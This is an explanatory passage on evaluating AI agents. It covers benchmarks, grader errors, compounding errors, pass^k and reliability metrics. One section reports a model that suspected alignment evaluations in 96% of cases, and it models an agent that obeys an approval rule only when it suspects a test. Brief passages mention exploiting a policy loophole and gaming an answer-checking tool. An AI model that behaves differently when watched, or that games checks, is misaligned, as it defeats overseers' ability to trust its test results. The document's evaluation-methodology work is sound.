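DynamicMCPBench grades effects. Kamiński and colleagues built it as a program that can generate tests for any set of MCP servers:

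1. A language model reads the descriptions of the tools and writes realistic goals.
2. An agent pursues each goal on the live servers, and the program records its calls and the results.
3. A second model turns a successful trajectory into a task with *checkpoints*, which are the effects that a solution must produce. It can also list forbidden actions, such as deleting the wrong file.
4. The program checks that the original trajectory meets every checkpoint and discards the task if it doesn't.
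5. The agent under test attempts the task three times, receiving recorded results instead of live ones. It solves the task only if all three runs pass (a measure called pass^3).

The live servers keep changing, but the recordings give every model the same environment. A checkpoint can accept any of several tools. For example, one task asks the agent to compare Apple, Microsoft and Google, including a year of share prices, and the agent may get the prices with either of two tools.

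The same task shows how hard it is to write fair checkpoints. The request lists company information, quarterly earnings and price history, but the checkpoints also require yearly balance sheets and income statements, which the original agent happened to fetch. Another agent could reasonably fetch only the listed data and fail. The benchmark is meant to ignore the final answer, but one checkpoint in this example requires certain words in the closing message.

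Kamiński and colleagues tested 24 models on 750 tasks using 121 servers. The best solved 51%, the weakest 7%, and no model solved 31% of the tasks. Success fell as the number of tools that had to be used in sequence increased:

| Length of the tool chain | Tasks solved in all three runs |
|---|---|
| 1–2 tools | 39% |
| 3–4 tools | 23% |
| 5 or more tools | 13% |

These are averages over all 24 models. Longer tasks are probably harder, but the grader may account for part of the fall. If an agent makes a reasonable call that has no close match in the recording, it gets an error and may fail, and a long task offers more opportunities for this. The annotators examined the results of one model, some of them more than once, which gave 975 comparisons between a person and the grader:

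| | Person: pass | Person: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 488 | 26 |
| Grader: fail | 230 | 231 |

The grader was usually right when it passed a run, but human annotators would have passed half of the runs it failed. Of the runs the annotators checked, the grader passed 53% and the annotators passed 74%. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often an agent would satisfy its users. Comparisons between models are still somewhat uncertain, because the annotators checked only one model and the grader may be stricter with others.

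Success also depends on the number of tools available. The main test gives the agent the tools it needs plus eight distractors. In a smaller test of four models on 150 tasks, the models had to find the tools in a catalog of 1,168, using a search program that showed them the eight that best matched the request. Success in a single run fell by 16 to 23 percentage points. The best of the four models fell from 54% to 31%, but reached 40% when the search returned 32 tools. A company whose agent has to search a large catalog should include that search in its test.

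### How tests go wrong

Wrong reference answers are common enough to change an evaluation's conclusions. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues audited the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench and found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' results on all 50 tasks with their results on the 26 sound ones. Every agent was significantly more accurate on the sound tasks. Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success, also improved.

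For example, suppose an agent states 90% confidence on every task. It passes 24 of the 26 sound tasks but only 8 of the 24 faulty ones, mostly because the answer key is wrong. Its overall success rate is 64% (32/50), which makes it look badly overconfident, but it succeeds on 92% of the sound tasks, close to its stated confidence. A company that relied on the 64% figure might have people check far more of the agent's work than necessary. The set of sound tasks is small, though, and removing the faulty ones did not reliably improve the measures of consistency and robustness.

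Running the reference solution through the grader catches many such faults. When Kamiński and colleagues did this for their 750 tasks, the reference solution failed on 104, because some tasks predated the check. Models passed 12% of those 104 tasks and 55% of the rest. Removing the faulty tasks raised every model's score by about six points and left the ranking unchanged.

Graders can also be too strict or contradict the instructions. On CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous and that some results involved chance and could not be reproduced exactly. After corrections and a move to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%, but we can't tell how much each change contributed. In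 some tasks from METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, the instructions gave a target score but the grader required a higher one, so a model that stopped at the stated target failed.

The agent that found a loophole in an airline's policy is a harder case, because the test's designers had not decided whether loopholes were allowed. If the airline is willing to let customers use the loophole, the grader should accept it. If not, the airline should correct the policy, since a real customer could find the loophole too. An agent that asks a sensible question instead of guessing raises a similar problem. τ-bench has a simulated customer who can answer, but in DynamicMCPBench such an agent can fail.

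Sometimes a test doesn't measure the intended model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's safeguards intercepted certain prompts before they reached Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's own applications, including the Claude Code harness, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Testers who connected to the model directly got a refusal, and their score depended on whether they counted it as a failure or sent the prompt to Opus 4.8. Answers from both models count when a company wants to know how the complete product behaves, but a researcher comparing models has to separate them.

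Anthropic generally advises distrusting a score until somebody has read some of the trajectories behind it. Benchmarks also lose their value as agents improve, because a test that every good agent passes can't show which is better. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, already lists τ²-Bench Telecom and τ³-Banking, both successors of τ-bench, as legacy evaluations.

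### When a model suspects a test

An agent may behave differently in use than in testing, even when the task is sound and the grader is correct. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported a test of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic has said that such suspicion makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict, according to Help Net Security (November 2026).

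Considering the possibility of a test doesn't prove that the model acted differently because of it. The figure also comes from tests of alignment, and an ordinary request about a kettle may arouse less suspicion. But if behavior does depend on suspicion, the failure rate in a test is a mixture:

failure rate = s × f₁ + (1 − s) × f₂,

where s is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, f₁ is its failure rate in those runs and f₂ is its failure rate in the others. Suppose the refund agent never breaks the $100 approval rule when it suspects a test but breaks it in 5% of other runs. With s at 96%, the test shows a failure rate of 0.2%. If the agent is suspicious of only 10% of real customers, the rate in use is 4.5%, more than twenty times as high.

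Repeating the same test adds limited evidence, because the agent would suspect a test in all but about 40 of 1,000 runs. If it broke no rule in those 40, its true failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test could still be as high as 7% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The limit would be 0.3% if all 1,000 runs were informative. Identifying the 40 runs is also uncertain, because an agent may suspect a test without writing it down.

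An agent's suspicion that it is being tested matters more when testers want to know whether it will follow a rule it could break, for example when a customer presses it to skip the approval for a $140 refund, than when they want to know whether it can complete a task. An agent that completes the kettle refund has shown that it can do so, whether or not it suspected a test. Testers can make the environment more realistic by using ordinary names, plausible order histories and the same tools as in the live system. They can also apply the same grader to records of real conversations. If the agent breaks the approval rule more often in those conversations than in similar test cases, the risk is higher than the test results suggested.

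## What component results say about the whole, and what they miss

The simplest way to predict a whole run from its parts is to multiply. If a run needs n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the run succeeds with probability

P(success) = pⁿ.

With p = 0.98 and n = 20, this gives about 0.67, so an agent that gets 98% of its steps right would fail a third of its 20-step tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level s:

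n = ln(s) / ln(p).

The chance of success falls to one half after about 34 steps if p is 0.98 and about 69 if p is 0.99. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the number of steps the agent can complete with the same chance of success. The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that steps don't affect each other, and that the agent never corrects an error.

### Does the multiplication hold?

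*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether multiplying the success rates of separate subtasks predicts the success rate of the whole chain. It ran 19 models in simulated web services, both on chains of up to 20 related subtasks and on each subtask alone. For chains of two, the product matched the observed rate, at about 84%. For chains of 20, the product was 41%, but the models passed 74%, excluding two chains that no model ever passed.

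Part of that gap comes from the grading. The grader checked only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depended on, so an agent could skip the others and still pass. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains made a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask. The result shows that the simple product can be badly wrong, but not how much the agents gained by recovering from errors.

*BioAgent* (2026) tested a laboratory robot that could correct its mistakes. With this recovery switched off, single skills succeeded 96.9% of the time on average. Multiplying that rate over 24 consecutive skills gives a 47% chance of completing them all, and the robot completed the first 24 skills of one procedure in 20 of 40 runs. With recovery on, it completed them in 30 of 40. Multiplication therefore gave a close estimate without recovery but too low an estimate with it.

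If we assume that the agent repairs a fixed share r of its errors before they do damage, the chance of an unrepaired error at each step is (1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 0.98 and r = 0.75, recovery lowers this chance from 2% to 0.5% and raises the chance of success over 20 steps from 67% to 90%.

Such repairs are common in robot control. In *LEAF* (2026), GPT-6 Astra made and repaired an error in 87% of the tasks it completed at the first attempt. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), agents recovered from 58% of failed actions by the end of the episode. But a robot can often see that it has dropped something, whereas an agent that refunds the wrong customer may get a normal confirmation and so not notice the mistake.

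The success rate is also higher, for the same average error rate, when errors share a cause. Suppose the refund agent makes no errors in 80% of its runs, but in the other 20% the customer's message is confusing and every step has a 10% chance of error. The average error rate is still 2% per step, but over 20 steps the agent succeeds in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9²⁰ = 82% of runs, because the errors are concentrated in the runs with confusing messages.

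Dependence between steps can also make the whole worse than tests of single steps suggest. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors by turn 15. When the researchers inserted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong totals rose. The Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show this effect.

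In repeated runs of the Toolathlon benchmark, a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to leave the usual path if the previous call had left it, even after researchers controlled for model and task (cited in Wang, Wen and colleagues, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026).

An agent can do worse on even the first steps of a task when the task is longer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two models the same problems but asked for twice as many steps in one version. In all four experiments, accuracy on the shared first steps was lower in the longer version. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. Tests of single decisions should therefore include some full contexts taken from late in real runs.

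Inferring the reliability of single steps from results on complete tasks is just as risky. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed a constant failure rate per minute of human working time as a baseline. Later analyses appeared to show that the rate falls as a task goes on, and Ord accepted this in 2026. But Zhao proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same decline. Suppose half the tasks have a 2% chance of failure at every step and the other half 20%. The agent doesn't become more reliable on any task, but the average failure rate falls from 11% at the first step to 2.4% at the twentieth because by then almost all the surviving runs are on easy tasks.

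*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". The product of the component success rates is mainly useful to testers as a baseline. A whole-task success rate far below it suggests that the components interfere with each other. A rate far above it suggests that the agent recovers from errors, that component failures share causes, or that the grader is lenient.

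### When every part passes and the whole fails

Suppose find_order returns the kettle's price in cents, as 3800, while issue_refund expects dollars. Each tool passes its own tests because each mock uses the unit its developer had in mind. When the agent uses the tools together, it requests a refund of $3,800 instead of $38, and the customer has to wait because the harness holds the request for human approval. The agent fails this way every time, even though the product of the two tools' pass rates is 100%.

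Overlapping tools cause failures that occur less regularly. If the shop adds a tool called issue_store_credit and describes it as "returns the customer's money", the model may choose it for some refunds. The model would still pass the old tool-selection test if that test offered only the original five tools. Bandi and colleagues test for this difficulty in MCP-Atlas by taking many of the unneeded tools from the same servers as the needed ones. An agent may have to choose between a map tool that calculates distances and one that looks up coordinates.

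An agent can also lose information between steps. A customer might say early in a long conversation that a kettle was a gift and that the buyer mustn't get an email. If the harness drops that request when it condenses the history, the agent will send the usual confirmation email. A separate test of the email decision would still pass if it gave the agent the full conversation.

An agent can also do the earlier work correctly and fail at the last step. In APIFlow-Bench, 77% of the failed runs on the 20-subtask chains that at least one model passed had the correct final state but a wrong or incomplete final answer. Two of the nine chains accounted for 167 of these 169 failures, so the failures probably reflect those tasks more than agents in general. Still, a developer who saw only the failure rate might try to improve tool calls that already worked.

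### When a part fails and the whole passes

An agent can fail a test of a single decision and still complete the task, because it may recover from its mistake. For example, if it requests a refund for order 4471 and the tool returns an error because that order belongs to another customer, the agent can correct the number and refund the right order.

An agent may also pass an end-to-end test by luck. Suppose check_payment_status is broken and always returns "complete". Every kettle run passes as long as the payments go through. The fault appears only when a payment fails and the agent tells the customer that the money has arrived. The tester should repair this tool whatever the end-to-end score is, but an occasional mistyped order number may matter little if a safeguard reliably catches it.

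*AgentProcessBench* (2026) examined each step of 1,000 trajectories and found incorrect steps in successful runs as well as failed ones. The model with the lowest task success, a small version of Qwen3, had relatively high step accuracy. Ranking models by step accuracy can therefore give a different order from ranking them by task success.

### Finding what one part contributes

One method is *ablation*, in which the tester removes or replaces one part, leaves the rest unchanged and reruns the same tasks. If the refund agent completes 70% of its tasks with the old policy search and 78% with a new one, the new search adds eight percentage points to this agent's completion rate. The tester needs enough runs to know that the difference isn't chance.

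Another method is to replace the part with a perfect stand-in, often called an oracle. For example, the tester could skip the policy search and put the correct passage into the context. If success rises from 70% to 90%, a better search could gain up to 20 points. If it rises only to 72%, the developer should work on other parts. Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so the remaining failures had to come from carrying out the plan.

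Both methods can mislead when parts depend on each other. Suppose find_order returns the wrong delivery date, the policy search returns an outdated rule, and either fault alone makes the agent refuse the kettle refund. Replacing only one part leaves the other fault in place, so neither replacement appears to help, even though replacing both solves the problem.

A *factorial* design finds such cases by testing every combination of the chosen options. Here is an invented example with two kinds of instructions and two turn limits:

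| | 10 turns | 30 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 50% | 48% |
| Detailed instructions | 55% | 80% |

If a developer starts with short instructions and a limit of 10 turns, and changes one thing at a time, better instructions add 5 points and more turns subtract 2. The developer would probably keep the limit at 10 and end up with 55%. Making both changes adds 30 points, which is 27 more than the sum of their separate effects. This difference is called the *interaction*, and it arises because the extra turns help only when the agent has instructions that explain how to use them.

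The drawback is the cost. Five choices with three options each already make 243 combinations, and each one needs repeated runs.

### A factorial study of five choices

The coding-agent experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues had a factorial design. Its four tasks were to estimate the redshifts of galaxies (which are related to their distances) from images, answer astronomy questions, recognize promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene starts) and predict how RNA molecules fold. In each task, the agent could use published specialist models, but it had to work out which to use and write the code to run it.

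The main experiment tested 432 configurations per task, covering every combination of five choices with three or four options each (4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3). It ran each configuration five times on each of the four tasks, for a total of 8,640 runs. Later experiments with other models and an extra tool brought the total to 18,240 runs.

On three tasks the specialist was better than the agent's own language model, and the researchers measured how much of the gap the agent closed:

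gap closed = (agent's score − language model's score) / (specialist's score − language model's score).

In RNA folding, the language model alone scored 0 and the specialist scored 0.735. The agents averaged 0.628, so they closed 85% of the gap between the two. Runs that didn't finish received no score.

The table shows the effect of each choice on these three tasks. An effect of 1 means that the best and worst options differed, on average, by as much as the typical spread between repeated runs of one configuration.

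| Choice | Options | Promoters | Redshift | RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | None; name of the right specialist; how to call it; full recipe | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Model size | Three sizes of Qwen3.5 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | None; used once and discarded; kept for later steps | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time budget | 5, 10 or 20 minutes | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Request to verify | Four strengths, from none to "don't submit unless convinced" | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

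Information had the largest effect on every task. It also made runs cheaper and faster and reduced the agents' overconfidence. But the size of the effect depends on which options were compared. The full recipe contained working code for the hardest part of the task, so it is not surprising that it beat a larger model. Even so, a developer should try writing better instructions before paying for a bigger model.

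The astronomy questions show that giving an agent more information can also make it less accurate. The language model alone answered 97% correctly and the specialist only 67%, so the agent should have ignored the specialist. Instead, it used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 69%. The full recipe, which explained how to run the specialist, lowered the agent's accuracy from about 71% to 62%. Testing the language model alone would not have shown that the complete agent would do so much worse.

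#### Time helps only some agents

The effect of extra time depended on what the agent knew. These are the average scores for redshift, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average:

| Information | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.43 | −0.71 |
| Name of the specialist | −0.51 | −0.52 |
| How to call it | −0.61 | −0.38 |
| Full recipe | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A study that varied only time would have found that more time hurts, helps or makes no difference, depending on what information the agent had. The researchers suggest that an agent without enough information spends the extra minutes on a bad approach. The evidence for this interaction between time and information is borderline (p = 0.055), but the evidence for an interaction between information and model size is strong on the other two tasks.

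More time also lowered the small model's average score and raised the large model's. Part of the decline came from weak runs that would have timed out under the shorter limit but now received a score. The decline disappeared when the comparison included only configurations with at least three finished runs at every time limit.

#### Asking for verification and supplying a tool

Asking the agent to verify its answer changed little. In the two models tested with a tool under different prompts, the share of runs that checked the answer against reference data rose from 19% with no request to verify to 22% with the strongest request. About three quarters of runs checked only the format.

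The researchers then gave the agent a tool that scored its current answer against the correct one. The share of runs with a real check roughly tripled, regardless of the prompt. The medium-sized Qwen model closed 92% of the gap, up from 82%, and Step-3.7-Flash, from another company, closed 89%, up from 87%. Runs also took longer and cost more. Agents could have used the tool to find the answer by trial and error, but only 4.4% of runs appeared to do this, and excluding them barely changed the results.

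This tool has access to the correct answer, which a real agent rarely does, so the gains are closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary checking tool would achieve. For the refund agent, the result suggests that check_payment_status will help more than an instruction to "make sure the refund worked".

#### How far the results carry over

The main experiment used a single model family, and its ranking doesn't hold for every model. Information also had the largest effect for Step-3.7-Flash, but for Claude Sonnet 5 the time budget had the largest effect on all three tasks. In a smaller experiment on two medical tasks with the Qwen models, information again had the largest effect. All the tasks involve running specialist scientific models, which has little in common with customer service, and the experiments didn't vary memory or the number of agents. A developer can copy the design for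 another agent but shouldn't assume the same ranking.

### Which test answers which question

| Test | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| One tool, or the harness with a scripted model | Does issue_refund reject a second refund? | Will the model request the right refund? |
| One decision by the real model | Does the model request $38 after reading the policy? | Will it still do so late in a long run? |
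| Two or more connected parts | Do find_order and issue_refund use the same unit? | Does the customer get a correct email? |
| Complete task | Does the customer get the right refund? | Which part should the developer improve? |
| Complete task with one part replaced | How much could a better policy search add to this agent? | Would it add as much with another model? |
| Complete task with several parts varied together | Do more turns help only with detailed instructions? | Do the results hold for options and tasks outside the test? |

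## Measuring reliability over repeated runs

One successful run of the kettle task shows that the refund agent can complete it, but not how often it will. To find that out, the tester repeats the run and counts the successes.

### pass@k and pass^k

Testers usually turn these counts into one of two probabilities. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. With k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. As k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) credits pass@k to Chen's 2021 work on models that write code, and pass^k to the developers of τ-bench.

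If every run succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time therefore has a 35% chance of ten successes in a row.

The tester doesn't know p and has to estimate both values from c successes in m runs. The usual estimate looks at every possible group of k recorded runs and takes the share of groups that meet the condition:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

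pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. Suppose the refund agent completes the kettle task in 7 of 10 runs, and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. All three runs succeeded in 35 of these groups, so pass^3 is 35/120 = 0.29. Only one group consists of the three failures, so pass@3 is 119/120 = 0.99. For a whole benchmark, the tester calculates the value for each task and averages the results.

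Substituting 0.7 for p in pᵏ would give 0.34 for pass^3. This estimate is too high on average, because p³ rises more steeply as p grows, so a lucky count raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky count lowers it. The estimate from groups is unbiased if the runs are independent.

The estimate of pass^k can still be very noisy when k is close to m, the number of runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. It estimates pass^8 at 2.2% and describes this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 17%. Ten runs of this agent would often give nine successes instead of eight, which would raise the estimate to 20%. About one time in nine, all ten runs would succeed and the estimate would be 100%. When m equals k, as in *WRIT* (2026), which used four runs per task and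 reported pass^4, the estimate for any one task can only be 0 or 1. An average over many tasks is steadier, but a tester who cares about one particular task needs many more runs than k.

Which of the two measures to use depends on what happens to the failed runs. If a coding agent makes three attempts and a reliable set of tests picks out the one that works, pass@3 is the right measure. It would be badly misleading for the refund agent, because a failed run may already have paid the wrong customer and nobody can simply discard it.

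### What an average success rate can hide

Here are two invented agents with the same average success rate:

| Agent | Average | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 75% of the time on every task | 75% | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Always solves three quarters of the tasks and never the rest | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The shop could give the second agent the tasks it always solves and send the others to a person. It couldn't divide the work this way with the first agent, which might fail on any request.

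Real agents lie somewhere in between. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran each model 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. The grader checked the final state of the business's records.

| Model | Average success | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

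Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on average success and by 30 points on pass^20. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would be only 0.03%, so the actual figure means it has many tasks it almost never fails. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks. A developer who saw only that figure might think the model had nearly mastered the benchmark.

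The gap also appears on *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, where scores fell by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3. Chatbots show a gap even on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, December 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4% on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time.

These measures assume that the runs don't share a cause of success or failure. Suppose the refund agent succeeds 90% of the time when the shop's server is fast and 30% when it is slow, and the server is slow on a quarter of days, so the average success rate is 75%. The probability that three runs all succeed is 0.75³ = 0.42 if they are on different days, but 0.75 × 0.9³ + 0.25 × 0.3³ = 0.55 if they are on the same day. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends comparing the observed values with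 those expected from independent runs, and investigating any large gap before treating the runs as independent.

An average over tasks can also hide changes in individual tasks, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out. If an agent always solved the kettle task and always failed the coffee machine task, and an update reverses these results, the average pass^k stays the same. The tester should therefore keep the counts for each task.

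### The Princeton framework

pass^k falls both when an agent is less capable and when it is less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They divide it into four dimensions, which they adapted from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries:

- *Consistency*: does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task?
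- *Robustness*: does it still succeed when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently?
- *Predictability*: does its stated confidence show when it is likely to fail?
- *Safety*: how often does it break a rule, and how serious are the consequences?

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet fit agents, because nobody can list in advance all the websites, tools and requests an agent will encounter. They instead propose twelve practical metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

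#### Consistent outcomes

For T tasks, where p̂ₜ is the share of runs that succeeded on task t,

outcome consistency = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

With five runs, a single task can get one of three scores:

| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

A completely unpredictable agent should score 0, but with few runs it doesn't. If each run is a coin flip, all five runs agree in 2 of 32 equally likely sequences, four agree in 10, and three agree in 20. The average score is (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32 = 0.2. In general, the expected score for a task with success probability p and K runs is

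(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K,

so the floor for a coin flip is 1/K. If C is the average over many tasks, 1 − (1 − C) × K/(K − 1) removes the excess. A score of 0.84 from five runs becomes 0.80.

An earlier version of the metric had a worse problem. Its estimate of variation gave every task with mixed results a negative score, which the formula raised to 0. An agent that succeeded in four of five runs therefore scored no better than one that succeeded in three. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* says that four readers independently reported the mistake and that the researchers replaced the formula. The outcome consistency range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave earlier in *New Paper* is therefore not comparable with current scores, which run from 0.55 to 0.87.

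An agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, because the metric deliberately leaves out accuracy. The score therefore should not be read alone. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, includes an agent that answered only 12.9% correctly. Its outcome consistency was 0.84, equal to the best agents' scores.

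The score also depends partly on accuracy. An agent with an average success rate of a can't score below (2a − 1)², because results can't vary much when nearly all runs fail or nearly all succeed. At 12.9% accuracy, the minimum is 0.55.

#### Consistent paths and costs

Two metrics compare the paths of repeated runs. One ignores the order of the calls and compares how often each run used each tool. It is 1 minus the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between pairs of runs. For two runs with tool shares P and Q, and M = (P + Q)/2, this divergence is

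JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

It is 0 if the runs used the tools in the same proportions and 1 if they had no tool in common.

The other metric compares the order of the calls. For each pair of runs, it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, and divides that count by the length of the longer sequence. The score is 1 minus the average over all pairs. The table compares three possible second runs with the refund agent's usual five calls.

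| Second run | Same tools | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the same five calls | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reads the policy before looking up the order | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Checks the payment status twice | 0.98 | 0.83 |

*Resource consistency* measures whether the cost, time or number of calls is stable among successful runs. For each resource, the tester divides the standard deviation by the mean, which gives the coefficient of variation (CV), and then calculates

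resource consistency = exp(−average CV).

If the refund agent's runs cost 6 cents on average with a standard deviation of 3 cents, the coefficient of variation (CV) for cost is 0.5. If they take 6 calls on average with a standard deviation of 1.2, the CV for calls is 0.2. The average of the two CVs is 0.35, so resource consistency is exp(−0.35) = 0.70.

The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, paths and resources, with the two path metrics averaged first.

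All the runs in the table served the customer equally well, so the path metrics penalize harmless variety. Rabanser and colleagues agree that variety can be useful, and suggest leaving the path metrics out of the overall score where it is welcome. An agent that knows several routes may cope better with an obstacle, and a writing assistant shouldn't produce the same story every time. But varied paths make an agent harder to audit, and some differences are worse than others.

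### Which differences between runs matter?

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) studied this with 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact's address and sending an email, or finding a free hour in a calendar. The agents had ten simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. Each of six models attempted every task ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. Yagubyan set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its output, to 1.0, a common default.

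The study compared the order of the tools with the same formula as the Princeton metric. It also measured *argument consistency*, the overlap between the arguments at each step:

argument consistency = shared name-value pairs / all distinct name-value pairs.

Suppose two runs call issue_refund for order 4417 and $38, but one gives the reason as "cracked" and the other as "arrived damaged". They share two of the four distinct pairs, so the score is 0.5.

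The agents usually chose the same tools in the same order (average score 0.87), but the arguments they passed to those tools varied more (0.69). Vague requests such as "What should I focus on this week?" lowered argument consistency to 0.52, from 0.72 for clearer ones. The final messages matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons, so a test that requires exact wording would nearly always fail.

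Agents failed more often when their choice or order of tools varied between runs. Where tool order was highly consistent (at least 0.90), 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% where it was less consistent. Consistency in tool arguments was not significantly related to correctness. Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless and that developers can use consistent tool order as a sign of reliability without grading the results.

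The first conclusion goes too far for an agent that handles money. The grader required certain tools, so any run that left one out was both different and wrong. It checked only key arguments, and loosely, so many differences in arguments couldn't count as errors. But refunding $83 instead of $38 is also a difference in arguments, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in Princeton's τ-bench runs. The correlation between tool order and success is also modest (r = 0.32), and it may partly reflect easy tasks, on which agents are both more consistent and more often correct.

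The study also found that 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps. Yagubyan suggests comparing these steps with a reference run and flagging any that differ. This check takes little compute, but it would also flag harmless differences, such as a refund agent reading the policy first when the reference run did not.

Early differences also mattered in a live system that answers questions about product documentation, where a small difference in arguments or in the number of calls could determine whether the agent ever saw the right page. Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, ran 739 questions ten times each. The agent found the correct page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. In a fifth of the pairs of runs that diverged, the runs first differed in how many searches the agent started at once in its first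 search step.

### Does the agent know when it will fail?

A company can tolerate more failures if the agent gives a warning before they do damage. To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues showed each agent the record of its finished run and asked for a confidence score between 0 and 100, which they divided by 100. They used three metrics:

- *Calibration* compares confidence with actual success. The tester sorts N runs into bins by confidence, and calculates 1 − Σ (n_b/N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|, where n_b is the number of runs in bin b, ȳ_b their success rate and c̄_b their average confidence.
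- *Discrimination* is the share of pairs, each made up of one successful and one failed run, in which the successful run has the higher confidence. Ties conventionally count as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance.
- The *Brier score* reflects both. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. (The usual Brier score is the average itself, so lower is better there.)

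Suppose two agents each succeed in seven of ten runs. Agent A always states 70% confidence. Agent B states 95% in its successful runs and 30% in its failed ones.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier | 0.79 | 0.97 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which three runs failed. With Agent B, a person could catch every failure by checking only the three runs with low confidence.

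The framework uses the Brier score as its overall measure of predictability, but that score can rise simply because an agent succeeds more often. An agent that always states 90% confidence would score 0.32 if it succeeded in 16.7% of runs and 0.79 if it succeeded in 74.6%. Its discrimination would be 0.5 in both cases, because its confidence doesn't distinguish successes from failures.

### How bad are the failures?

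*Compliance* is the share of runs without a rule violation. *Harm severity* looks only at the runs with violations. The worst violation in each run gets a weight of 0.25 if it is low, 0.5 if it is medium and 1 if it is high, and the metric is 1 minus the average weight. A higher score therefore means less harm. The combined safety score is

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity).

Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 4 of 100 runs, with two low-severity violations, one medium and one high. Compliance is 0.96, the average weight is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.5, and harm severity is 0.5. The safety score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98.

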